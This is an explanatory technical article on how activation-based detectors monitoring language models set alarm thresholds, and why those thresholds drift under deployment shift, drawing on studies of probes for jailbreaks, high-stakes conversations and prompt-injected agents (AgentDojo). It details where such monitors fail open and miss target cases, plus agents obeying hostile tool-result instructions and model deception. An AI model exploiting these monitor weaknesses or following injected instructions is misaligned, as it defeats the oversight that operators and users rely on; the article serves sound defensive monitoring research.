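# Deployment shift and alarm thresholds in detectors that read a model's internal states

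## How a detector reads a model's internal states and raises an alarm

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run separate programs to monitor them for misuse and malfunction. In many of these monitors, a second model classifies the text of the prompt or the answer. A white-box detector computes a score from signals inside the monitored model, such as the vectors of numbers it produces while turning a prompt into an answer, rather than from the text alone, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers have built such detectors to catch requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), deception by the model itself, and conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. An input, output or action that a detector should catch is called a target case, and any other is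 called benign.

Before release, developers test a detector on labelled examples. The results may not hold on real users' traffic months after the threshold was set, perhaps after the monitored model has changed. The reasons lie in how the score is computed and how the threshold is chosen.

### From a prompt to a score

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds information from the preceding text. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers each, so a prompt of 200 tokens yields 16,000 hidden states before the model begins its answer.

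A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for networks that classify images. They took the hidden states h of one layer and fitted weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicted the image's label, while the network itself stayed unchanged. They compared their probes to thermometers at many points of the network, which take a reading without altering what they measure. An alarm needs only two classes, so the matrix W shrinks to a single vector w, and the score of a token is

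z = w·h + b.

To compute w·h, the detector multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and z is larger for states further along it. Many implementations pass z through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid preserves order, so a threshold on z and the corresponding threshold on σ(z) raise the same alarms.

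To train w and b, developers run labelled prompts through the model, store the hidden states, and adjust w and b to reduce a penalty for high scores on benign cases and low scores on target cases. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes this way to detect conversations whose text suggests that the model's output could lead to significant harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by cross-validation on the training data. At the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the hidden states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, and found that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

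A probe of this kind scores each token, so the detector must combine the scores to make one decision about the prompt. This step is called pooling, and the choice of rule can change the decision. Suppose a prompt has four tokens with scores −2, −2, 4 and −2, and the threshold is 0. The mean is −0.5 and the last token's score is −2, so neither raises an alarm, but the maximum is 4 and does. In an exponential moving average, each new value could be half the current score plus half the previous average. Starting from 0, this average peaks at 1.25 on the third token and raises an alarm if the detector uses that peak. McKenzie and colleagues compared several rules on conversations unlike their training data. The mean and two weighted averages did best, and the last token did consistently poorly, probably because a judgement about stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Other rules work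 better for other tasks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found the mean weak at detecting requests about biological weapons, since a dangerous passage may make up only a small part of a long prompt.

Linear probes are the simplest white-box detectors. Other detectors compare a prompt's gradients (the changes that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights) with those of known harmful prompts, or track how the prompt's hidden states move among stored examples from layer to layer. All of these detectors compare a single number with a threshold, so most of what is true of a probe's alarm also applies to the others.

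### From a score to an alarm

Suppose that a developer tests a detector on 1,000 benign and 100 target cases, with this result at one threshold:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign cases | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Target cases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All cases | 70 | 1,030 | 1,100 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of target cases that raise an alarm, here 60%. Together, the two rates are the detector's operating point at this threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the 40 missed target cases but also flag more of the 990 benign cases that raised no alarm, so each threshold has its own operating point. Precision is the share of alarms that are target cases, here 60 of 70, or about 86%. It is calculated from both rows of the table, so it depends on the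 base rate, the share of target cases among all cases in deployment. The base rate in the table is about 9%, probably far higher than in a public chatbot's traffic.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a random target case scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. It measures how well the score ranks cases overall, and it can be high even when the detector is useless at the threshold that matters. If each of the 100 target cases in the example scores above 950 of the 1,000 benign cases and below the other 50, the AUROC is 0.95. But at a threshold that only the ten highest benign scores exceed, which gives an FPR of 1%, the detector catches none of the target cases.

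Real results show the same pattern in a less extreme form. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, yet the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), a study of four white-box jailbreak detectors, therefore recommends judging such detectors by their TPR at a stated low FPR, with AUROC as a complement.

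A rate also needs an alarm unit, which is what one alarm is counted against: a token, a message, a conversation or a whole task. McKenzie and colleagues compute one score for each conversation. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* produces a new score with every token the model writes, smoothed over neighbouring tokens so that a single spike does not set off an alarm. A conversation of 1,000 tokens then has hundreds of chances for a false alarm, so an FPR of 0.1% per token could mean false alarms in far more than 0.1% of conversations.

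### What an alarm sets off, and what it costs

How many false alarms a service can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. If it blocks the answer, each false positive means a user is refused an answer to an innocent question. If it only sends the case to a slower and better classifier, a false positive just uses some computing time. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues use a probe in this second role. They ran the system for a month in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system, which combines the probe's score with a second classifier's, would have refused 0.05%. Customers would probably not accept a refusal rate of 5.5%. For their own probes, McKenzie and colleagues consider a false positive rate of 20 to 40% tolerable in a first filter.

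The tolerance has a limit because the average compute per case is the probe's compute plus f times the second classifier's, where f is the share of traffic that the probe escalates. If a change in traffic raised that share from 5.5% to 50%, the second classifier would run about nine times as often.

Developers use probes mainly because they add little computation. The model has to compute its hidden states anyway to answer, and the probe adds only a multiplication and a sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. (They assume 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers and 5,376 numbers for the same model, which would raise the estimate to about 667,000 operations, still a tiny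 fraction of the classifier's.) Anthropic's earlier *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate text classifier for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the service by roughly a quarter.

Greater accuracy is not the usual reason for using probes. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of target cases, while the best text-based monitor caught 55%. But the two kinds of monitor tend to fail on different cases, which makes combining them attractive. *Activation Monitoring*, a comparison of probes with text classifiers, found their errors uncorrelated. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind now uses probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini.

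### Three bodies of data

A detector depends on data both to score prompts and to set the threshold for an alarm. Reports of a detector's accuracy can easily conflate these two uses, but Tehabsim and colleagues separate them in their notation. They write the score of a prompt x as s(x; R), where R is the labelled data that shaped the score, and the threshold as τ(R, C), where C is the calibration set, the benign cases whose scores the developer uses to set the threshold. For a linear probe, R is the training set. Their own linear probe, for example, learned its weights from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. They set its threshold using other prompts, with 200 from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, in one arrangement and about 1,000 typed by real users in another.

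Replacing the calibration set changes the threshold but not the scores. Training the detector on a new training set changes the scores, including those of the calibration cases, so the developer has to set the threshold again.

Deployment traffic is the third body of data and, unlike the other two, it is unlabelled. An operator can count the conversations that raise an alarm, but people or a better classifier must review them to determine how many of the alarms were false. To learn how many target cases the detector missed, someone must search the traffic that raised no alarm. The share of conversations that raise an alarm approximates the FPR only if target cases are so rare that almost all traffic is benign. Anthropic's researchers make that assumption when they estimate costs, and it is plausible for most public services.

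Nothing guarantees that deployment traffic resembles the calibration set, and developers often leave the threshold alone once the detector is running. A threshold that stays the same while traffic or the model changes is a frozen threshold, and the FPR it produces on new traffic is the realised FPR. Calibration transfer is the extent to which a threshold keeps its intended FPR on benign traffic outside its calibration set. When transfer fails badly, the detector can fail closed, flagging far more benign cases than intended, or fail open, flagging far fewer. The gradient-based detector in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) failed closed when a threshold that flagged 8.74% of synthetic benign conversations flagged 90.85% of real ones. The error can also be small and in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems of text classifiers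 to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found refusal rates of 0.073% and 0.038% on Anthropic's own traffic.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Machine-learning papers use "calibrated" in two senses, one of which is that scores can be read as probabilities: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this sense and reports that the large networks of the time were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated. One remedy for poor calibration, Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and c on held-out labelled data and replaces the score σ(z) with σ(az + c). If a is positive, all cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The alarms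 don't change either, provided the threshold is converted to the new scale.

Cunningham and colleagues write that they calibrated a classifier to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. They mean that the threshold yields the intended rate of alarms, and they make no claim about what a score of 0.8 means. A threshold can yield the intended rate even when the scores are systematically too low or too high. McKenzie and colleagues plotted their probes' scores against the labels and found that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes, by amounts that varied widely across datasets. A developer could still pick a threshold with a false positive rate close to 1% on any one of those datasets.

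The two properties also respond differently to changes in the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of a target case. Target cases then become ten times rarer relative to benign ones, while the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. A score of 0.8 now corresponds to a chance of about 29%, but the FPR at any given threshold does not change. From here on, "calibration" refers to the threshold and its FPR.

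### What deployment can change

With the probe's weights and its threshold both frozen, five kinds of change can still alter what the alarms are worth:

| Change in deployment | What happens to the scores | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different benign traffic | Benign scores shift against the threshold | can move | stays | can move |
| Different target cases | Target scores shift against the threshold | stays | can move | can move |
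| Longer inputs or repeated checks | Pooling covers more tokens, or one case gets several chances to cross the threshold | can move | can move | can move |
| Updated model | The same text produces different hidden states | can move | can move | can move |
| Different base rate | Nothing; only the mix of cases changes | stays | stays | moves |

The last row follows from the definitions. If π is the base rate, then

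precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

FPR is a rate among benign cases and TPR a rate among target cases, so neither depends on how common target cases are. If the detector in the earlier table ran on 10 target cases per 1,000 benign ones instead of 100, it would still flag 10 benign cases and 60% of the target cases, but only 6 of its 16 alarms would be true.

In practice, these changes tend to happen together. A new version of a model may bring new users who send longer documents and ask about other topics, and a wave of attacks raises the base rate and introduces unfamiliar target cases at the same time. Even without labels, an operator can observe the share of all traffic that raises an alarm, which is the denominator of the formula above. This share rises when π, TPR or FPR rises (as long as TPR exceeds FPR), so a sudden jump in alarms may mean more attacks, better detection of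 the same attacks, or a threshold that no longer fits ordinary traffic. Distinguishing these causes requires labelled cases from the new traffic.

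## Choosing a threshold and what a calibration sample can guarantee

A detector can keep its AUROC while its false alarms multiply, because AUROC reflects only the order of the scores. A developer has to rely on the calibration set to control the FPR, and the size of that set limits which rates they can guarantee.

### Why AUROC does not fix the alarm rate

Suppose that benign scores follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and target scores follow N(3, 1). At a threshold of 2.326, the FPR is 1% and the TPR is 75%. The difference between a random target score and a random benign one has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(3/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). This probability, 0.983, is the AUROC. Now the scores change while the threshold stays at 2.326:

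| Change to the scores | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| Only target scores fall by 1 | 0.921 | 1% | 37% |

If every score rises by 1, the detector fails closed and raises nine times as many false alarms. The TPR rises too, so a developer who checked only target cases would think the detector had improved. If every score falls by 1, the detector fails open. It raises almost no false alarms but misses 63% of target cases. In both cases, moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores restores the original operating point. When only the target scores fall, moving the threshold doesn't help, because the detector can now catch at most 37% of target cases at an FPR of 1%.

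Other changes that preserve the order of the scores can move the operating point too. If every score in the example increases by 50%, the AUROC is still 0.983, but at the old threshold the FPR is 6% and the TPR is 93%. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that, for classifiers in general, a model's outputs on two data sets can have the same AUROC but very different distributions, so the best threshold for one may be a poor choice for the other.

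The two kinds of change in the table need different repairs, as Varshney (2026) showed with constructed data in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. The paper is about quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that running it takes fewer computing resources. This slightly alters the model's hidden states. Researchers often use AUROC to check whether a probe trained on the original model still works on the quantised one. Varshney simulated 1,200 cases, applied known disturbances to them, and kept the probe and its threshold fixed.

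One disturbance was a translation, which moved all scores by a constant. The AUROC stayed at 0.804, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, little better than a coin toss. The other was attenuation, which weakened the signal that separates the classes but left the surrounding noise as it was. The AUROC fell to 0.759 under moderate attenuation and to 0.670 under severe attenuation, with accuracies of 0.675 and 0.579. Varshney then refitted only the threshold. This recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large translation, but only 17% and 37% of the accuracy lost to moderate and severe attenuation. (The loss is the gap to a probe retrained on the disturbed data.)

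Varshney recommends telling the two apart by plotting each input's new score against its old one and fitting a line. After a translation, the line has a slope of 1 and every point lies on it. After moderate attenuation, the slope was 0.69 and the points scattered. This check needs no labels, but both versions of the model must score the same inputs, so it cannot diagnose a change in the traffic itself. Because Varshney constructed the disturbances, the experiment establishes what AUROC can detect, but not how often real quantisation translates or attenuates a probe's scores.

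### From a quantile to a guarantee

The usual way to set a threshold starts from a budget α, the highest FPR the developer will accept. The developer scores m benign cases and sorts the scores from the highest, T₁, to the lowest, Tₘ. With 1,000 cases and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, T₁₁. If there are no ties, ten calibration scores exceed it, so the FPR on the calibration set is exactly 1%. In general, the threshold is T_r, where r − 1 is the largest whole number that does not exceed αm. This quantile rule requires no target cases and no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

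But the calibration set is only a sample, and another sample would have produced a different threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated how often the rule sets the threshold too low. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with about half the cases benign, and for each set chose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. Because they knew the distributions, they could compute each threshold's true FPR. It was at most 5% for only about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better.

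Their remedy is to pick a higher-ranking score as the threshold and to calculate the remaining risk. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. The threshold T_r has a true FPR above α if it lies below t, which happens when at most r − 1 of the m calibration scores exceed t. Each calibration score exceeds t with probability α, independently of the others, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

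P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(m, j) · α^j · (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1.

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The developer chooses an acceptable risk δ of a bad threshold, often 5%, and takes the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. The formula depends only on m, α and r, so it applies to any detector with continuous scores. The result is called an order-statistic guarantee because T_r is an order statistic, meaning the score at a given rank in a sorted sample.

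With 1,000 calibration cases and a budget of 1%, a threshold set at the eleventh-highest score has a 58% chance of exceeding the budget on new traffic. The chance falls to 6.6% at the sixth-highest score and 2.9% at the fifth-highest, so a developer who wants 95% confidence of staying within the budget would use the fifth-highest.

The most cautious finite threshold that the calibration set offers is its highest score. For r = 1 the sum shrinks to (1 − α)^m, the probability that none of the m scores exceeds t. If even this is larger than δ, no score in the calibration set can serve as a threshold with the desired confidence. A finite threshold therefore requires

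m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, this comes to 59 benign units for a budget of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/α.

With the bare minimum, the threshold is so high that the detector misses target cases it could have caught. The true FPR at the r-th highest of m scores averages r/(m + 1) over possible calibration sets, which can be far below the budget. For a budget of 1% at 95% confidence, the two normal distributions from above give these figures:

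| Benign calibration units | Threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | fifth-highest score | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.84% | 73% |

A developer who knew the benign distribution exactly could use the full 1% and would catch 75%. Collecting more benign data therefore improves detection of target cases even when the probe stays the same.

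Experiments often use fewer calibration cases than the minimum. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests probes on models that turn written instructions into robot movements, and uses only 40 to 47 benign instructions to set the probes' thresholds for an FPR of 1%. One per cent of 47 is less than one case, so the threshold is in effect the highest benign calibration score. Even if the instructions were independent, the chance that such a threshold's true FPR exceeds 1% would be between 62% and 67%. In one run, the highest benign calibration score was 0.0009, and the resulting threshold flagged 6 of 10 benign control instructions for a task left out of calibration. The paper treats its monitor rates as indicative only.

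### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation requires new benign units to come from the same distribution as the calibration units; otherwise, the confidence level is meaningless. For example, a threshold set on curated prompts has no guarantee on messages from real users, and enlarging the curated set only gives a more precise estimate of the quantile for curated prompts.

The units must also be independent. A calibration set of 1,000 messages from 20 users contains much less information than 1,000 unrelated messages if each user's messages tend to score alike. The sample size must be counted in the same units as the false alarms, so an operator who wants to limit false alarms per conversation must count conversations and use each one's highest score.

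Calibration cases should not be used in training. Training lowers the scores of benign training cases, so new benign cases tend to score higher, and a threshold set on the training cases would be too low. Tong and colleagues therefore train the classifier on one half of the benign cases and set the threshold on the other.

Tied scores are a smaller problem, but they can break the guarantee if the implementation mishandles them. Suppose rounding gives 50 of 1,000 calibration cases the top score of 1.00, and the threshold is 1.00. A detector that flags scores at or above the threshold flags all 50, for an FPR of 5%, while one that flags only scores above the threshold flags none. The guarantee still holds under the stricter rule when scores tie, although the detector may raise fewer alarms than the budget allows.

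The risk δ applies to each threshold separately. If an operator sets a new threshold from fresh data every month, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of 20 successive thresholds exceeds its budget can be as high as 64%.

### Conformal risk control

Some developers settle for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, which requires fewer cases. *RankShift* (2026), a method for detecting changes in databases, uses a simple version. For a new score X it computes

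p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as X) / (m + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most α. The extra 1 stands for the new score, which joins the m calibration scores in the ranking. The method assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than independent draws from one distribution. A new benign score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

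With 1,000 calibration scores and a budget of 1%, this rule puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score, one rank above the plain quantile. The FPR averages just under 1% over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, but the developer has only one of them, and there is a 46% chance that its threshold gives an FPR above 1%.

Conformal risk control extends this reasoning to other kinds of error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that check an answer while the model is still writing. At each step the monitor receives a safety signal, and it raises an alarm the first time the signal falls below a threshold λ. (Low values mean danger here, the reverse of a probe's score.) An alarm at any step of a safe answer counts as one false alarm for the whole answer. If k of n safe calibration answers would raise an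 alarm, the developer chooses the largest λ for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget. The formula counts the next answer as a false alarm in advance. Even with k = 0, it requires n to be at least 1/ε − 1, which is 19 answers for a budget of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. These are about a third of the numbers for 95% confidence.

For developers who want that confidence, Schirmer and colleagues offer a second procedure that uses an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate instead of the measured rate. They recommend it when a single violation would have serious consequences and calibration data are plentiful.

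The main addition is that the budget can limit any error that can only grow, or only shrink, as the threshold rises. Missed detections qualify, so a developer can limit the share of unsafe answers that raise no alarm. This requires labelled unsafe answers exchangeable with future ones, which is hard to meet when attackers deliberately change their methods. It also doesn't limit false alarms, and in the experiments of Schirmer and colleagues a low rate of misses came with a high rate of false alarms.

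*CORA* (2026) limits a different error for agents that operate mobile apps: the expected share of proposed actions that are unsafe and that the agent carries out anyway. A 1% budget is easy to misread because its strictness depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions. If fewer than 1% of proposed actions are unsafe, the agent can carry out every proposed action and stay within the budget.

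Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitors on mathematical solutions and on harmful conversations. In the mathematics test, a separate model scored each step of solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both procedures kept false alarms within their set limits and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more elaborate method, which trains a separate estimator for every step, flagged them later.

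Most of these signals came from external models, so the study is only indirect evidence about white-box detectors. One comparison did use a signal from the model that wrote the solution, which was the probability it had assigned to the least likely token in each step. With a false-alarm rate near 30%, this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, while the external scorer caught more than 90%. A poor signal can meet the same limit on false alarms as a good one but miss more cases.

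The conformal correction also does not protect a threshold on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control to the tool calls of language-model agents, calibrating on three collections of tools and testing on a fourth. A conformal threshold for all calls together stayed within its budget in 12 of 24 conditions, and a simpler frozen threshold did so in 14. The paper states that the conformal guarantee does not extend to the unseen collection.

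### Four monitors with locked thresholds

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) is the most direct test of these ideas on probes. Gao used the order-statistic rule to set thresholds with 95% confidence for budgets of 5% and 10%, locked them, and then measured the alarms on test data. Each task had three monitors, one using text, one using hidden states, and one using both.

The tasks differ in what the monitor must predict. The first uses the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, LASR, the monitor predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B has written anything, whether it will refuse a request. The third is AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools. After the agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model, has read such a result, the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out the instruction. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench,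 an agent works in customer-management software and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail the task.

AgentDojo needs its own rule for counting alarms because the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counts towards the FPR if at least one attempt was safe, and it raises a false alarm if any safe attempt scores above the threshold. A case counts towards the TPR if at least one attempt was unsafe, and the monitor detects it if any unsafe attempt scores above the threshold. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts counts towards both rates.

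| Task | Benign calibration units | Monitor | AUROC | FPR / TPR, 5% budget | FPR / TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| | | Probe and text | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR | 372 | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| | | Probe and text | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | Probe | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
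| | | Probe and text | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | Probe | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | | Probe and text | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Before analysing the operating points, Gao required a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets. No monitor achieved this, not even the one with an AUROC of 0.957. Adding a probe to the text monitor still raised the TPR at the 5% budget, from 37.8% to 64.2% on high-stakes conversations and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. It brought no gain on AgentDojo.

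The audit has several limits. The analyses of the first two tasks are retrospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks. In LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also occur in the training data, although the combined monitor's TPR at the 5% budget was still 70.7% on the other 762. Gao fixed the plans for the two agent tasks in advance, but both fell short of a planned minimum: AgentDojo had 38 cases with an unsafe attempt instead of 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 benign task templates in its test set instead of 29. Both agent tasks use one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model. Gao did not choose the tasks as a random sample, so the results can show how a monitor can fail but not how common the failures are.

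### Why a locked threshold fails

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign task templates as calibration units, but a 10% budget requires at least 29 and a 5% budget at least 59. Gao's procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity, and the monitor never raised an alarm. The resulting FPR of zero is not evidence that the monitor works well. More benign templates would have allowed a finite threshold, though that threshold might still have been useless.

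Even a calibration set above the minimum size can be small enough to reduce detections. On the high-stakes conversations, 69 units were enough for a 5% budget, but only the highest score among them qualified as the threshold. The average FPR at such a threshold is 1/70, or 1.4%, and the combined monitor's realised FPR was 0.7%. Its TPR of 64.2% was therefore measured at an FPR well below 5%, and a larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections. The small calibration set is part of the reason the TPR was this low despite an AUROC of 0.957.

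On LASR the calibration set was much larger, and the main obstacle at the 5% budget was that some target cases scored no higher than the highest-scoring benign ones. This overlap caused most of the misses, since removing the safety margin for 95% confidence would have raised the share of refusals caught at that budget only from 71.9% to 74.8%. The problem was more severe for a probe on AgentDojo that averaged hidden states over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

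*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes on matched harmful and harmless requests, warns that comparing similar prompts in pairs can hide overlap between harmful and harmless scores. Suppose a harmful question about chemistry scores 5 and its harmless counterpart 4, while a harmful question about locks scores 2 and its harmless counterpart 1. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful question about locks also flags the harmless one about chemistry.

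Training for the relevant part of the score range may reduce overlap. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. Gao retrained the LASR probe to maximise only the area under the curve between FPRs of 0 and 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer selecting probes by AUROC would have rejected the one that did better at this budget. This is weak evidence for the training method because Gao had already inspected the test results, and because a variant aimed at the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

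AgentDojo had enough calibration units for both budgets, but its 10% threshold produced too many false alarms in the test. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which gave a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on its FPR. In the test, 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) raised false alarms. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%, so bad luck in drawing the calibration set is unlikely to explain the result. Gao used different user tasks in the two sets because a deployed agent would also meet new tasks, and this may have been enough to change the scores.

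The size of the mismatch depends on the alarm unit. The combined monitor's threshold was set for a 10% FPR but gave 20% with ten attempts per case. When Gao recalibrated the threshold for one, three and five attempts, the FPRs were between 10.6% and 11.8%. Gao made these comparisons after the main test and on fewer cases, so they do not show that the threshold transfers at five attempts. They do show that the 18.7% is a result about repeated attempts, so an operator should not apply it to an agent that tries each task once.

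A pooled FPR can be within budget while the FPR for one part of the traffic exceeds it. AgentDojo divides its tasks into four suites, including one that simulates the workplace chat service Slack. At the 5% budget, every detection came from the Slack suite, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms, so the monitor's FPR was 2.7% overall but 14.3% in that suite. The order-statistic guarantee covers only the mixture of cases in the calibration set. To guarantee a 5% limit for each suite at 95% confidence, Gao would have needed at least 59 independent benign cases from each suite, but the whole test contained only 75.

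An operator with labelled cases from new traffic can compare the frozen threshold with the best threshold for that traffic. This shows how many misses come from a threshold that transfers poorly and how many come from overlapping scores. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this comparison for jailbreak detectors. A quantile threshold set on benign prompts kept its intended false positive rate on similar data. When the benign prompts changed, it caught 3% of the target cases in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, while an ideal threshold would have caught 25%. Recalibration could therefore recover at most 22 percentage points, and catching the other 75% of cases would require a better score.

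## When ordinary traffic differs from the calibration prompts

A threshold guarantee covers only benign cases like those in the calibration set. To find out how a threshold behaves elsewhere, a tester needs a second benign set, B, that shares no prompts with the calibration set C. The tester sets the threshold on C, freezes it and counts the alarms on B. The monitored model, the detector's weights, the pooling rule and the alarm unit all stay the same. In the notation of Tehabsim and colleagues, the realised FPR is

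FPR on B = (number of prompts x in B with s(x; R) > τ(R, C)) / (number of prompts in B).

Calibration transfer is good if this rate is close to the budget α for which the tester set the threshold. A gap can have two causes, which a bound in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* keeps apart. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m calibration prompts,

true FPR on new traffic ≤ α + √(log(2/δ) / (2m)) + γ.

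The square root is the sampling error. At 95% confidence, it is 9.6 percentage points for 200 calibration prompts and about 1 point for 20,000. The last term, γ, is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two benign populations that score below the threshold. It does not depend on m, so more prompts from the old source cannot reduce it. The bound is too loose for setting thresholds.

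For a linear probe with weight vector w that scores a single hidden state, the average benign score shifts by w·(μ_B − μ_C), where μ_B and μ_C are the average hidden states of ordinary traffic and the calibration prompts. Anything that moves the hidden states along w changes the scores, including a language, topic or formatting style that has nothing to do with harm. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a rise of two-thirds of a standard deviation is enough to raise the false positive rate from 5% to 16%.

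### From curated instructions to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured calibration transfer for four white-box detectors: a linear probe; MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states at each layer with stored benign and malicious prompts; GradSafe, which compares gradients; and HiddenDetect, which looks for signals related to refusal in the hidden states. As a baseline they used windowed perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words of a passage are to a language model. They monitored versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and took the target cases from twelve families of published jailbreak prompts.

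They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, the curated collection of instructions. They then counted alarms on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages that people had typed to chatbots. Separately, they reset the thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts and measured detection again. For the linear probe, the results were:

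| Monitored model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

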